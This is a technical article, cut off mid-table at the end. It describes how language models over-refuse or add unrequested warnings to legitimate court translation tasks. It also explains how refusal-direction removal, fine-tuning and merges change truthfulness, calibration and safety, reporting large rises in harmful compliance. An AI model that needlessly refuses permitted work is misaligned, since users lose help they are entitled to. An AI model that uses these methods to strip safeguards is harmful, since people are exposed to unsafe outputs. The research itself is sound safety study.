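At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, and each direction is also a list of numbers. Researchers measure how strongly an activation expresses a concept by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, which gives the activation's component along that direction. The dot in the formulas below stands for this operation.

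Refusal removal erases the component along a refusal direction. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an activation, the new activation is

x′ = x − (r·x)r

Let t be another direction of length 1, associated with truthful answers. The component along t becomes

t·x′ = t·x − (r·x)(r·t)

The last factor, r·t, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cosine is 0.3 and the activation has a component of 5 along r, the edit lowers the component along t by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. With r = (1, 0), t = (0.3, 0.954) and x = (5, 2), for example, the edit changes x to (0, 2), and the component along t falls from 3.41 to 1.91, even though the edit was meant to remove only the component along r.

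The size of this shift depends on the prompt. A question about a conspiracy theory might produce a component of 5 along the refusal direction, and a question about boiling eggs a component of 0.2. The edit would then shift the truthfulness component by 1.5 for the conspiracy question and 0.06 for the egg question. Anyone who checked the edited model only on harmless prompts could easily miss the change.

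A cosine of 0.3 would be far larger than expected by chance. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d. Activations in Qwen2.5 14B have 5,120 dimensions, so random directions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.014, and the edit would shift the truthfulness component by about 0.07 in either direction instead of 1.5.

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and some models may have no single truthfulness direction to compare. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that in three small models, refusal corresponded to a clear direction that controlled how replies began. In one of them, Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers also looked for a direction that marked correct answers, but the one they found predicted correctness little better than question difficulty did, and pushing activations along it had no consistent effect.

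Two directions can affect each other even when their cosine is zero. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one. Removing either direction still weakened the other in later layers, because each layer transforms its input nonlinearly. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing one direction must not change the expression of the other at any layer they examine.

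Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were independent in this stricter sense, so refusal appears to have more than one mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found that their directions differed but shared a substantial component. Two edits that remove refusal equally well may therefore act on different components, and perhaps only one of those components also affects truthfulness.

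### Why fine-tuning spills over

Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way reduces the error on the training examples, rather than erasing a chosen direction. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning must also change the model's outputs on other inputs, an effect they call spillover.

Their argument relies on gradients. The gradient of an output lists, for each weight, how much the output would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights along combinations of the training examples' gradients. In fine-tuning, these combinations make up the tangent space of the fine-tuning examples. Tangent-space overlap means that moving the weights within that space also changes outputs on other prompts.

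Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its output is (10, 0) on a training prompt and (3, 9.5) on an unrelated prompt. To raise its output on the training prompt by 5, gradient descent increases the first weight by 0.5, which also raises the output on the unrelated prompt by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Lowering the second weight by about 0.16 would cancel this side effect, but gradient descent doesn't change that weight because it doesn't affect the output on the training prompt.

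The general bound takes three steps, which are easiest to follow for a model whose outputs change in proportion to its weights:

1. Let g be the size of the gap between the model's original outputs and the new target outputs, and let σ be the largest change in the training outputs per unit of weight movement. To close the gap, the weights must move a distance of at least g/σ.
2. Let γ be the tangent-space overlap. It is the smallest typical change in the other outputs (the root mean square) per unit of movement within the tangent space. The other outputs must then change by at least γ times the distance moved.
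3. Spillover, which Awasthi and colleagues define as half the average squared change in the other outputs, is therefore at least ½(γg/σ)².

In the example, γ is 3, g is 5 and σ is 10. The bound is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, which equals the actual spillover. For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues proved a similar bound with a smaller constant, provided the gradients don't change too quickly as the weights move.

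The bound also shows why small weight changes don't prevent spillover. Spillover depends on how strongly the change affects the other outputs compared with the training outputs. If every gradient in the example were ten times larger, the first weight would need to move only 0.05 instead of 0.5, but the unrelated output would still rise by 1.5.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on small models, including one with a single attention layer. They trained each model on data from two groups, changed the labels of a few examples from one group, fine-tuned on those, and measured how the outputs changed for the other group. Spillover grew with the number of underlying dimensions the groups shared. Penalizing weight changes kept the weights much closer to their starting point, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. Spillover also increased when the researchers spread the second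 group farther away from the fine-tuning examples. By analogy, fine-tuning on refusals could change how a model responds to a prompt about history, even if the prompt looks nothing like a dangerous request.

The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, which is not the usual loss for language models, and only a few training examples. Its guarantee weakens with more examples, because each one adds directions and γ describes the direction with the least overlap. It also predicts only that outputs will change, and a change could be an improvement. It does not cover direct edits or merges, although a merge can inherit spillover from the fine-tuning that produced its task vectors. If outputs change roughly in proportion to the weights, halving a task vector halves both the intended change and the side effect.

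### TruthfulQA after refusal removal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of refusal removal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After refusal was removed, scores for general knowledge, science and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, but TruthfulQA scores consistently fell, by 1.0 point for Llama 2 70B and 5.9 points for Yi 6B.

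These scores come from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers on a list compared with the false ones. The model doesn't write an answer, so it can lose points without having had a chance to refuse.

Arditi and colleagues noted that Yang and colleagues saw the same drop in 2023 after fine-tuning away a model's safety training. The link therefore appears with two quite different methods, as we would expect if refusal and truthfulness share a mechanism.

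Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the measurement on seven newer models. They also trained an alternative refusal direction, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. The table lists the TruthfulQA scores.

| Model | Original | Usual direction removed | Alternative direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
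| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Removing the usual direction lowered truthfulness by 3.0 to 8.3 points. The alternative reduced this loss by about 40% on average, and on one standard set of harmful requests it kept harmful compliance within 2.3 points of the level reached with the usual direction. Much of the truthfulness loss was therefore avoidable. But every model still lost some truthfulness, and Qwen2.5 3B lost almost as much as it had with the usual direction.

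Model size doesn't predict the loss. In the older Qwen family that Arditi and colleagues tested, the loss shrank from 4.6 points at 1.8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 72 billion, but in the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model lost the most. The two research groups ran the benchmark with different settings, so small differences between their figures mean little.

#### A model for a criminal court

Some people have legitimate reasons to remove refusal. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to translate and summarize documents, including descriptions of violent and sexual crimes. The models sometimes refuse or add unrequested warnings. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues built a test of 5,200 such tasks from public rulings and used it to compare Llama 3.3 70B before and after refusal removal (*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual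 Criminal Law Courts*, 2026).

On the court tasks, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, and the share of answers with warnings fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. The researchers also ran standard benchmarks:

| Measure | Original | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.0 | 92.5 |
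| Refusal of safe prompts | 3.6% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance | 14.5% | 55.5% |

The TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points, while the other capability scores moved by less than a point. General damage to the model would probably have lowered those scores too. The original model refused few of the safe prompts, so most of the refusals the edit removed on these benchmarks were of harmful requests.

In this experiment, an automated tool searched different versions of the edit for one that made the model rarely refuse but otherwise changed its outputs little. Wuhrmann and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the version it selected, so we can't tell whether an average version would have reduced truthfulness as much.

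The edit may have made the model better at reporting what a document says, even if it also made the model worse at rejecting popular misconceptions. A judge model labeled 12.3% of the original model's summaries as softening or omitting explicit details, compared with 3.7% of the edited model's. Judges agreed only moderately on this label, and the edited model's summaries also differed in length, but Wuhrmann and colleagues saw the same tendency when they read examples.

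#### Careful and crude edits

A poorly made edit could accidentally damage truthfulness. An informal test on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open-weight model from Alibaba, compared a popular edited version with a more careful one. The maker of the popular version chose the refusal direction by a rule of thumb. The careful edit used the method of Arditi and colleagues, which compares many candidate directions and rejects those that disturb the model's behavior on harmless prompts.

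| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | TruthfulQA | Refusals on 39 test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 35 |
| Crude edit | 51.3 | 7 |
| Careful edit | 52.2 | 0 |

Crude editing accounted for about an eighth of the loss, though the tester had expected about three quarters. The careful edit still lost 6.2 points. It scored slightly better than the crude edit even though it removed more refusals, so less complete removal can't explain the difference. The test covered one model and few prompts, but its result is consistent with the larger studies, which also found that careful editing alone doesn't prevent the loss.

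Wollschläger and colleagues recovered much more of the loss, perhaps because they trained a new direction to limit side effects. The careful edit of Qwen3.5-27B was limited to the best existing direction. A search among candidates is likewise limited to the candidates available. If they all remove refusal by changing the same shared component, choosing more carefully won't help much.

### Knowing an answer and giving it

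A lower TruthfulQA score could mean that the edit erased information about which statements are true, or that the information is still there but influences the answers less. Another informal experiment tested these explanations in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones based on the model's activations.

The probe was right 87.3% of the time before refusal removal and 86.7% afterward, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment also gave the model one true and one false answer to each TruthfulQA question and checked which one the model rated more likely. The model favored the true answer on 49.9% of questions before the edit and 46.3% afterward. The edit therefore left information about truth readable inside the model but weakened the model's preference for true answers. Differences in the answers'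 length, word frequency and fluency explained at most 3% of the variation in this shift from question to question.

The effect was larger when models wrote their own answers. The original and edited versions of three models answered all 790 questions, always choosing the most likely next word to avoid randomness. A judge model marked any false claims without knowing which version had written the answer. An answer counted as false only if a second judge agreed.

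| Model | Answers with a false claim, original | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

In Qwen, 115 answers went from containing no false claim to containing one, and 20 changed the other way. Many of the new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. Asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the tune has no recorded composer, while the edited one named a composer who hadn't written it.

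Gemma showed no rise, and its small drop in the two-answer test was not significant either. This is hard to reconcile with the 8.3 points that the same model lost when Wollschläger and colleagues tested it. The scoring may explain the difference, because standard multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA often list several similar false answers, so a model can gain or lose points by favoring the answer unlike the others. The two-answer version removes that clue. The two edits may also have differed, and nobody has run both tests on the same edited Gemma.

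Another weakness is that the experiment tested only one edit of each model, so a different edit of Qwen might have produced a smaller or larger rise. The judges also came from the same model family and might share blind spots. Their agreement with human labels was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Errors of this size make the individual percentages uncertain, though they would have to favor one version of Qwen heavily to create a 12-point gap.

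Published results support parts of this account. The near-constant MMLU score in the court study suggests that removing refusal leaves factual knowledge in place. Arditi and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3 70B, edited to remove refusal, for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It explained that no such evidence exists and described the evidence for a round Earth. One answer doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can stop refusing and still correct a false premise.

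### Making a model more truthful can weaken refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) examined how increasing a model's truthfulness affects refusal. They used two existing methods to make Llama 3 8B more truthful. Both raised its TruthfulQA score but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

To study the effect more closely, the researchers trained a small addition to the model on false answers to TruthfulQA questions. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that led to more falsehoods, and shifting the activations the opposite way made the model more truthful. The table shows how the results changed with the size of the shift, on held-out TruthfulQA questions and two sets of harmful requests.

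| Push toward truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (toward falsehood) | 10.7 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The relation is far from a straight line. A push of 2 barely weakened refusal, and a push of 3 broke much of it.

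Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for the components responsible among the model's attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer fell. If the incorrect answer's log-probability fell further, the head had been supporting false answers. They ran the same test with refusals and harmful replies to find the heads that support refusal.

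Many heads appeared on both lists. When the researchers suppressed the top 20 of these in the original model, harmful compliance rose sharply, which confirms that the heads support refusal. The evidence that they also support false answers comes from switching them off one at a time.

The two functions were at least partly separable, even within the same heads. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify features in the overlapping heads that were related to refusal but not to false answers. They then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions and removed from each update the part that would have changed those features. They compared the result with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

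| Llama 3 8B | Commonsense questions | TruthfulQA | Harmful compliance, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8% | 52.8 | 0.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 80.8% | 50.3 | 2.9% |
| Refusal features protected | 82.7% | 53.3 | 0.6% |

The TruthfulQA figures here come from the standard multiple-choice score and aren't comparable with those in the previous table. Protecting the refusal features preserved refusal without reducing truthfulness. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because it also trained on 200 harmful prompts that ordinary LoRA did not use. Even so, these heads behave as if they contain separate features for refusal and false answers, and a precise enough edit can change one without the other.

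#### Opposite signs

These results conflict with the refusal removal studies in one respect. In those studies, truthfulness usually fell when researchers removed refusal, as if the two rose and fell together, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that refusal fell when they increased truthfulness.

A single pair of directions can't explain both why removing refusal makes a model less truthful and why adding truthfulness weakens refusal. If the refusal and truthfulness directions have a cosine of 0.3, removing refusal lowers the truthfulness component, as the studies found. But adding 5 units along the truthfulness direction would raise the refusal component by 1.5, which should make refusals more common. With a cosine of −0.3, adding truthfulness would weaken refusal, but removing refusal would make the model more truthful.

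In the breeder's equations, too, the correlation between refusal and truthfulness within one population is the same whichever trait the breeder selects on. The opposite signs therefore suggest that the two kinds of edit act on different components, or that they change different things that TruthfulQA scores the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a refusal can hide accurate information, as when a model declines to discuss crime statistics. A push toward truthfulness might therefore partly be a push toward answering. A strong push could also disrupt refusal along with other behavior, which would help explain the sudden jump between strengths 2 and 3.

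Someone searching among candidate models therefore can't use a single number to describe how refusal and truthfulness are linked. The correlation between the two traits may be positive among candidates made by removing refusal and negative among those steered toward truthfulness, so an estimate from one kind of candidate could have the wrong sign for the other.

### Does TruthfulQA partly measure refusal?

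A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that TruthfulQA may partly measure refusal. Arditi and colleagues observed that the benchmark "veers close to the territory of refusal", with categories that include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. If the model treats these questions a little like harmful requests, removing refusal will change its answers to them. The lower scores would then be a second measurement of the change in refusal, and truthfulness in general might be unaffected.

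Closeness to refused topics alone doesn't explain the loss. If it did, removing refusal should also lower accuracy on other dangerous subjects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this with questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction made refusals less likely when the model wrote a reply, but left the probability of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions essentially unchanged.

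The wording of TruthfulQA's answers might affect an edited model's score. Models answer the hazardous-topic test with a letter, whereas TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version scores whole sentences, and the true ones are often cautious. For example, on the question of whether juice fasts can detoxify the body, the listed true answer is that no scientific evidence shows this, and the false answers are that juice removes toxins. An edit that makes cautious sentences less likely would lower the score on this question even if it didn't change how the model represents facts about juice.

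Other evidence indicates that TruthfulQA scores do reflect truthfulness. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes experiments on making two 7-billion-parameter models forget hazardous knowledge. In one version, the researchers modified the models' internal representations by adding a vector associated with true answers. TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores rose by 6.6 points in both models, while a random vector raised them by at most 0.4. Removing the truth vector lowered the scores. However, the researchers derived the vector from one half of TruthfulQA and tested it on the other half, so it may have captured the cautious style of the benchmark's true answers as well as their truth.

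The alternative direction that Wollschläger and colleagues trained also counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the lower scores reflect only lost refusal. In Qwen2.5 14B, two edits that removed about the same amount of refusal lowered the score by 7.5 and 2.9 points. If lost refusal were the only cause, the two drops should have been about equal.

Free-form answers avoid the problem of scoring fixed sentences, but a model can decline to give one. A model that declines makes no false claim, so an edited model might assert more falsehoods just because it answers more questions. Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, while the edited model answers all 100 and gets 19 wrong. False answers rise from 15% to 19% of all questions, but only from 18.75% to 19% of the questions answered.

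For this to explain the whole rise in Qwen, from 18.6% to 30.6%, the original model would have had to decline about 39% of the questions. That seems too many for a benchmark that asks about harmless topics such as swallowed chewing gum and cracked knuckles. Longer answers could explain some of the rest, since each added detail could be wrong. A staff member who tried the edited model at the Swiss court noticed that it had become wordier. Counting declined answers separately, and measuring false claims per hundred words as well as per answer, would show how much of the increase these two effects leave unexplained.

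## Behaviors inherited together from a parent model

Two behaviors have shared ancestry when separate components produce them but they occur together because the same parent model had both. This is like linkage in genetics, where a breeder who selects for one gene also gets its neighbor on the chromosome, even if the two genes do unrelated things.

Linkage between two genes weakens over generations. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes swap segments, and sometimes a cut falls between the two genes. If this recombination separates them with probability c per generation, the association between them is multiplied by 1 − c each generation. With c = 0.1 and no selection, about 35% of the association is left after ten generations.

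A merge can separate a parent's behaviors in a similar way, by taking some layers mostly from one parent and the rest mostly from the other. This doesn't work when the same weights produce both behaviors.

### One mixing share or many

Suppose that parent A is blunt and careless and parent B is polite and careful. A gives blunt replies to 80% of prompts and makes careless mistakes on 30%, while B's figures are 20% and 10%. Tone depends on the early layers and care on the late ones. A searcher who is tired of politeness merges the two parents in different proportions and keeps the bluntest result. If each behavior changes in proportion to A's share of the relevant layers, which is a simplification, the candidates look like this:

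| Recipe | A's share, early layers | A's share, late layers | Blunt replies | Careless mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 26% | 12% |
| One share throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 20% |
| One share throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 74% | 28% |
| Separate shares | 0.9 | 0.1 | 74% | 12% |
| Separate shares | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26% | 28% |

If each candidate uses one share throughout, the trait correlation is 1, and the bluntest candidate is always the most careless. Every other behavior on which the parents differ, however unrelated, also varies with bluntness, because the candidates differ only in that share. If the searcher draws the two shares independently, the correlation is zero, and the bluntest candidate makes an average number of mistakes.

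Many searches fall in between. Suppose each block of layers gets a common share plus its own random adjustment. The correlation is then V/(V + U), where V is the variance of the common share and U is the variance of the adjustments. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the common share and 0.1 for the adjustments, the correlation is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. Larger adjustments lower it further.

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this works in real models. The team used SLERP to merge a medical version of Llama 3 8B, which often complied with harmful requests, with Meta's safety-trained version. Giving the medical parent 70% of the weight in every layer produced a medical score of 62.1 and a safety score of 79.4. Giving it 30% produced scores of 61.7 and 88.5. A third merge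 took the first and last layers from the safety-trained parent and the middle layers from the medical one, with a gradual transition between them. It scored 62.2 and 92.3.

The third merge was safer than the one that gave the safety-trained parent 70% of every layer, even though that parent's overall share of the third merge was only about half. The placement of each parent's weights therefore seems to have mattered, as well as the amount. However, the comparison didn't include a merge with an even mix in every layer, and the medical scores are too close to rank.

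### Safety lost through merging

Safety training was one of the first traits researchers tracked through model merges. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) combined general chat models, which usually refused harmful requests, with models specialized in science, mathematics or biology, which often complied. They gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts and had another model judge whether the answers were safe.

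The table shows the share of safe answers for merges made with TIES. In one version, the researchers tried many settings by hand. In the other, they used Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search and scored candidates only on subject questions. Both times, they reported the most accurate merge, regardless of how safe its answers were.

| Parents | Safe answers, each parent | Settings tried by hand | Evolutionary search |
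|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH (science) | 91.5%, 64.8% | 72.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM (biology) | 97.9%, 48.3% | 89.3% | 79.8% |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% | 76.5% | 49.1% |

All these merges were less safe than their safest parent, but they did not inherit safety in fixed proportions. With the hand-chosen settings, the science merge was below the midpoint of its parents' safety, and the biology merge was well above the midpoint of its own.

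The evolutionary search lowered safety by a further 9 to 27 points without making the merges more accurate. For the science pair, accuracy was 52.0% with the search and 53.7% with settings chosen by hand. Part of the safety loss came from the questions used in the search, which were generated by the parent models. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced them with real benchmark questions, the biology merge gave safe answers to 89.7% of harmful prompts instead of 79.8%. Including examples of refusals in the search also recovered much of the lost safety. With SLERP instead of TIES, the search made the biology merge slightly safer, so selecting for expertise doesn't always reduce safety.

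The three-parent merge is harder to explain by inheritance, since it was less safe than any of its parents. Song and Zheng likewise warn that merged models may show unsafe behavior that no parent had. Someone searching among merged models therefore can't assume that a merge will stay within the range of its parents' behavior.

The choice of parents matters more than the merging method, at least on simple tests. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges in *When Skills Meet Safety* and found that harmful compliance on a fixed set of prompts depended on the starting model and the parent they added to it, while four merging methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other.

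### When one parent's behavior crowds out the other's

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tried to combine two behaviors that might seem to go together, refusing harmful requests and recognizing how harmful they are. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to serve as parents. One learned from about 9,000 examples to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm. The other learned from about 262,000 examples to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. The researchers then merged the two with equal weights, using four methods.

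| Model | Correct harm ratings | Refusal of disguised harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Rating parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Refusal parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

The merged models kept almost all of the refusal parent's refusals of harmful requests and most of its refusals of harmless ones. They kept hardly any of the rating ability.

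These scores may underestimate how well the merges recognize harm. Guessing among four equally common levels would be right about 25% of the time, but the original model scored only 0.3%, probably because it seldom answered with a rating. A merge could also give ratings less often than its parent while keeping much of the knowledge behind them. A probe of the merged models' activations, like the one that separated true from false statements in Qwen, could test this.

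#### The size of the task vectors

The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles (cosine 0.011), so the parents' weight changes did not oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every block of the network. Choudhary and colleagues think this is why refusal prevailed in the merged model.

TIES is designed to favor large changes. Where the parents changed a weight in opposite directions, it kept the refusal parent's change 73.5% of the time. SLERP gave almost the same result as linear averaging because fine-tuning had barely changed the direction of the weights, and the merging software uses linear averaging for nearly parallel vectors.

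Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, worked out how closely a sum of two vectors at right angles follows the longer one. If the shorter vector's length is δ times that of the longer one, the cosines between the sum and the two vectors are

1/√(1 + δ²) for the longer vector

δ/√(1 + δ²) for the shorter vector

When the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the other vector, δ is 0.22. The merge then points almost the same way as the refusal vector, with a cosine of 0.98 to it and 0.22 to the other.

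Yoshida and colleagues tested the effect on image classifiers. Training one of eight parents at ten times the learning rate made its task vector five to seven times as long, and the merges' accuracy relative to their parents fell by up to 14%. Differences in length can be far greater in language models. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that task vectors from training on example answers and those from reinforcement learning differ in length about thirtyfold, and warns that the shorter vector isn't less important.

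#### The rerun with equal amounts of data

The refusal parent had learned from about 29 times as many examples as the rating parent. To check whether this difference caused the collapse, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal parent on 9,000 examples and repeated every merge. Large weight changes in the refusal parent became about forty times rarer.

If the difference in size had been the main problem, the rating ability should have come back. Instead, accuracy fell to 10.5% with linear averaging and SLERP, and was 0.4% with TIES. It improved only with the combination of DARE and TIES, to 20.0%, and that merge refused just 29.2% of disguised harmful requests. Choudhary and colleagues take this improvement as support for their explanation, but the results from the other three methods count against it, or at least suggest that size was only part of the cause.

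The rerun isn't a clean test, because the retrained parent also refused less on its own (77.0% instead of 88.0%). Rescaling the two original task vectors to the same length would be a more direct test, which Choudhary and colleagues leave to future work. Merging the rating parent with the unmodified original would also help, because an equal-weight average halves each task vector, and half of the rating vector may be too little to produce ratings even when no other task vector is added.

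Someone who chose the merge that refused least from the four in the rerun would also have chosen the one that rated harm best. This is because the parent that refused less happened to be the one trained to rate harm. With other parents, the merge that refused least could have been worse at rating harm, which is the side effect one might fear from removing refusal.

#### Which attention heads survived

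Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that each model needed, by switching off as many of the 104 heads as they could without hurting its performance. The rating parent needed 76 heads and the refusal parent 63, with 46 in common. Two random sets of those sizes would also share 46 heads on average, so the overlap does not by itself indicate a shared mechanism.

After linear averaging, the merged model still used 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal parent needed, but just 13 of the 30 that only the rating parent needed. The model merged using DARE with TIES used 5 of the refusal parent's 17 heads and 18 of the rating parent's 30, yet its ratings were almost never right, because the heads' weights had changed enough that they no longer performed the same function. Checking only which parts of a parent survived the merge would therefore have overestimated how much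 of its behavior remained.

### Why updates at right angles can interfere

The cosines don't fully explain why the rating behavior can disappear after merging. Adding a long vector at right angles to a short one doesn't cancel any of the short one, so the rating update is still in the merged weights unless the merging method trims it away. The other update can still suppress the behavior by changing the model's output on the same prompts.

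Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a formula for this. Let φ be the list of features that a prompt activates in the model, and let Δ be an update made for some other task. The damage that Δ does to the first task, measured as added loss, is

½ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the first task's prompts. In other words, multiply each prompt's features by the update, add up the products, square the sum, average the squares over all prompts and halve the result. The first task's own vector doesn't appear, so its angle to Δ makes no difference.

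Suppose a model has two features and a harm-rating prompt activates both, so φ = (1, 1). The rating vector is (0.3, 0) and the refusal vector is (0, 1.2). They are at right angles, and the refusal vector is four times as long. The output on this prompt should rise by 0.3, but adding both vectors raises it by 1.5. The damage, half the squared error, is ½ × 1.2² = 0.72. If the refusal vector were only as long as the rating vector, the damage would be ½ × 0.3² = 0.045, sixteen times smaller. If rating prompts activated only the first feature, the refusal vector would do no damage at any length.

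The formula is exact when the features stay fixed and only a final layer changes, and approximate for a whole network. Störk tested it on images of handwritten digits rotated to five angles. A plain average of the five solutions left residual interference of 0.38, while a merge that accounted for each task's features left 0.032 and came within two percentage points of the separate models' accuracy.

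The same reasoning probably applies to the two Gemma parents. Both learned from prompts about harmful requests, which probably activate many of the same features, although nobody has measured the overlap. This is the same problem as the spillover Awasthi and colleagues described, except that here one parent's training disturbs what the other learned.

Researchers differ on how useful it is to make task vectors orthogonal. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proposes this as a direct way to reduce interference. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) argues that a single direction in the weights can mix several abilities, so orthogonal vectors may still affect the same behavior. In Störk's analysis, orthogonality between the weights is the correct criterion only when each task uses all features equally and independently. A small cosine between two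 parent models is therefore weak evidence that a merge will keep both sets of behaviors.

### Calibration and the rest of instruction tuning

A merge can also combine an assistant with the base model it came from. A developer trains the base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, call all of this further training instruction tuning and found that it made every model they tested badly overconfident. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, average confidence in the Gemma 3 family rose from about 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

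Mixing the base model back in undid much of this. The table shows Gemma 3 12B at several mixing ratios. Accuracy and calibration error come from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning. ToxiGen is the toxicity test, and higher scores mean safer responses.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instructions followed | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
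| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.08 | 20.9% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the merge was more accurate than either parent and had less than half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned one. The 27-billion-parameter version gained about four points over its instruction-tuned parent. But the ToxiGen score fell steeply as soon as any of the base model was added, then stayed at about 43 for shares of 0.5 and below. This may be the lowest score the test can register for such a model, in which case the test would not detect any further loss. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merges behaved less safely without gaining hazardous knowledge.

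#### What a search on calibration alone would choose

Suppose someone made the nine SLERP merges with shares from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the lowest calibration error on MMLU-Pro. In each cell below, the first figure is for the instruction-tuned parent and the second is for the merge they would keep.

| Model | Share chosen | Calibration error | Accuracy | Instructions followed | ToxiGen |
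|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.1 | 0.53 → 0.08 | 39.8% → 43.2% | 77.1% → 20.9% | 86.4 → 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 0.45 → 0.07 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 71.4% → 31.6% | 82.8 → 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 37.7% → 36.1% | 73.0% → 21.1% | not tested |

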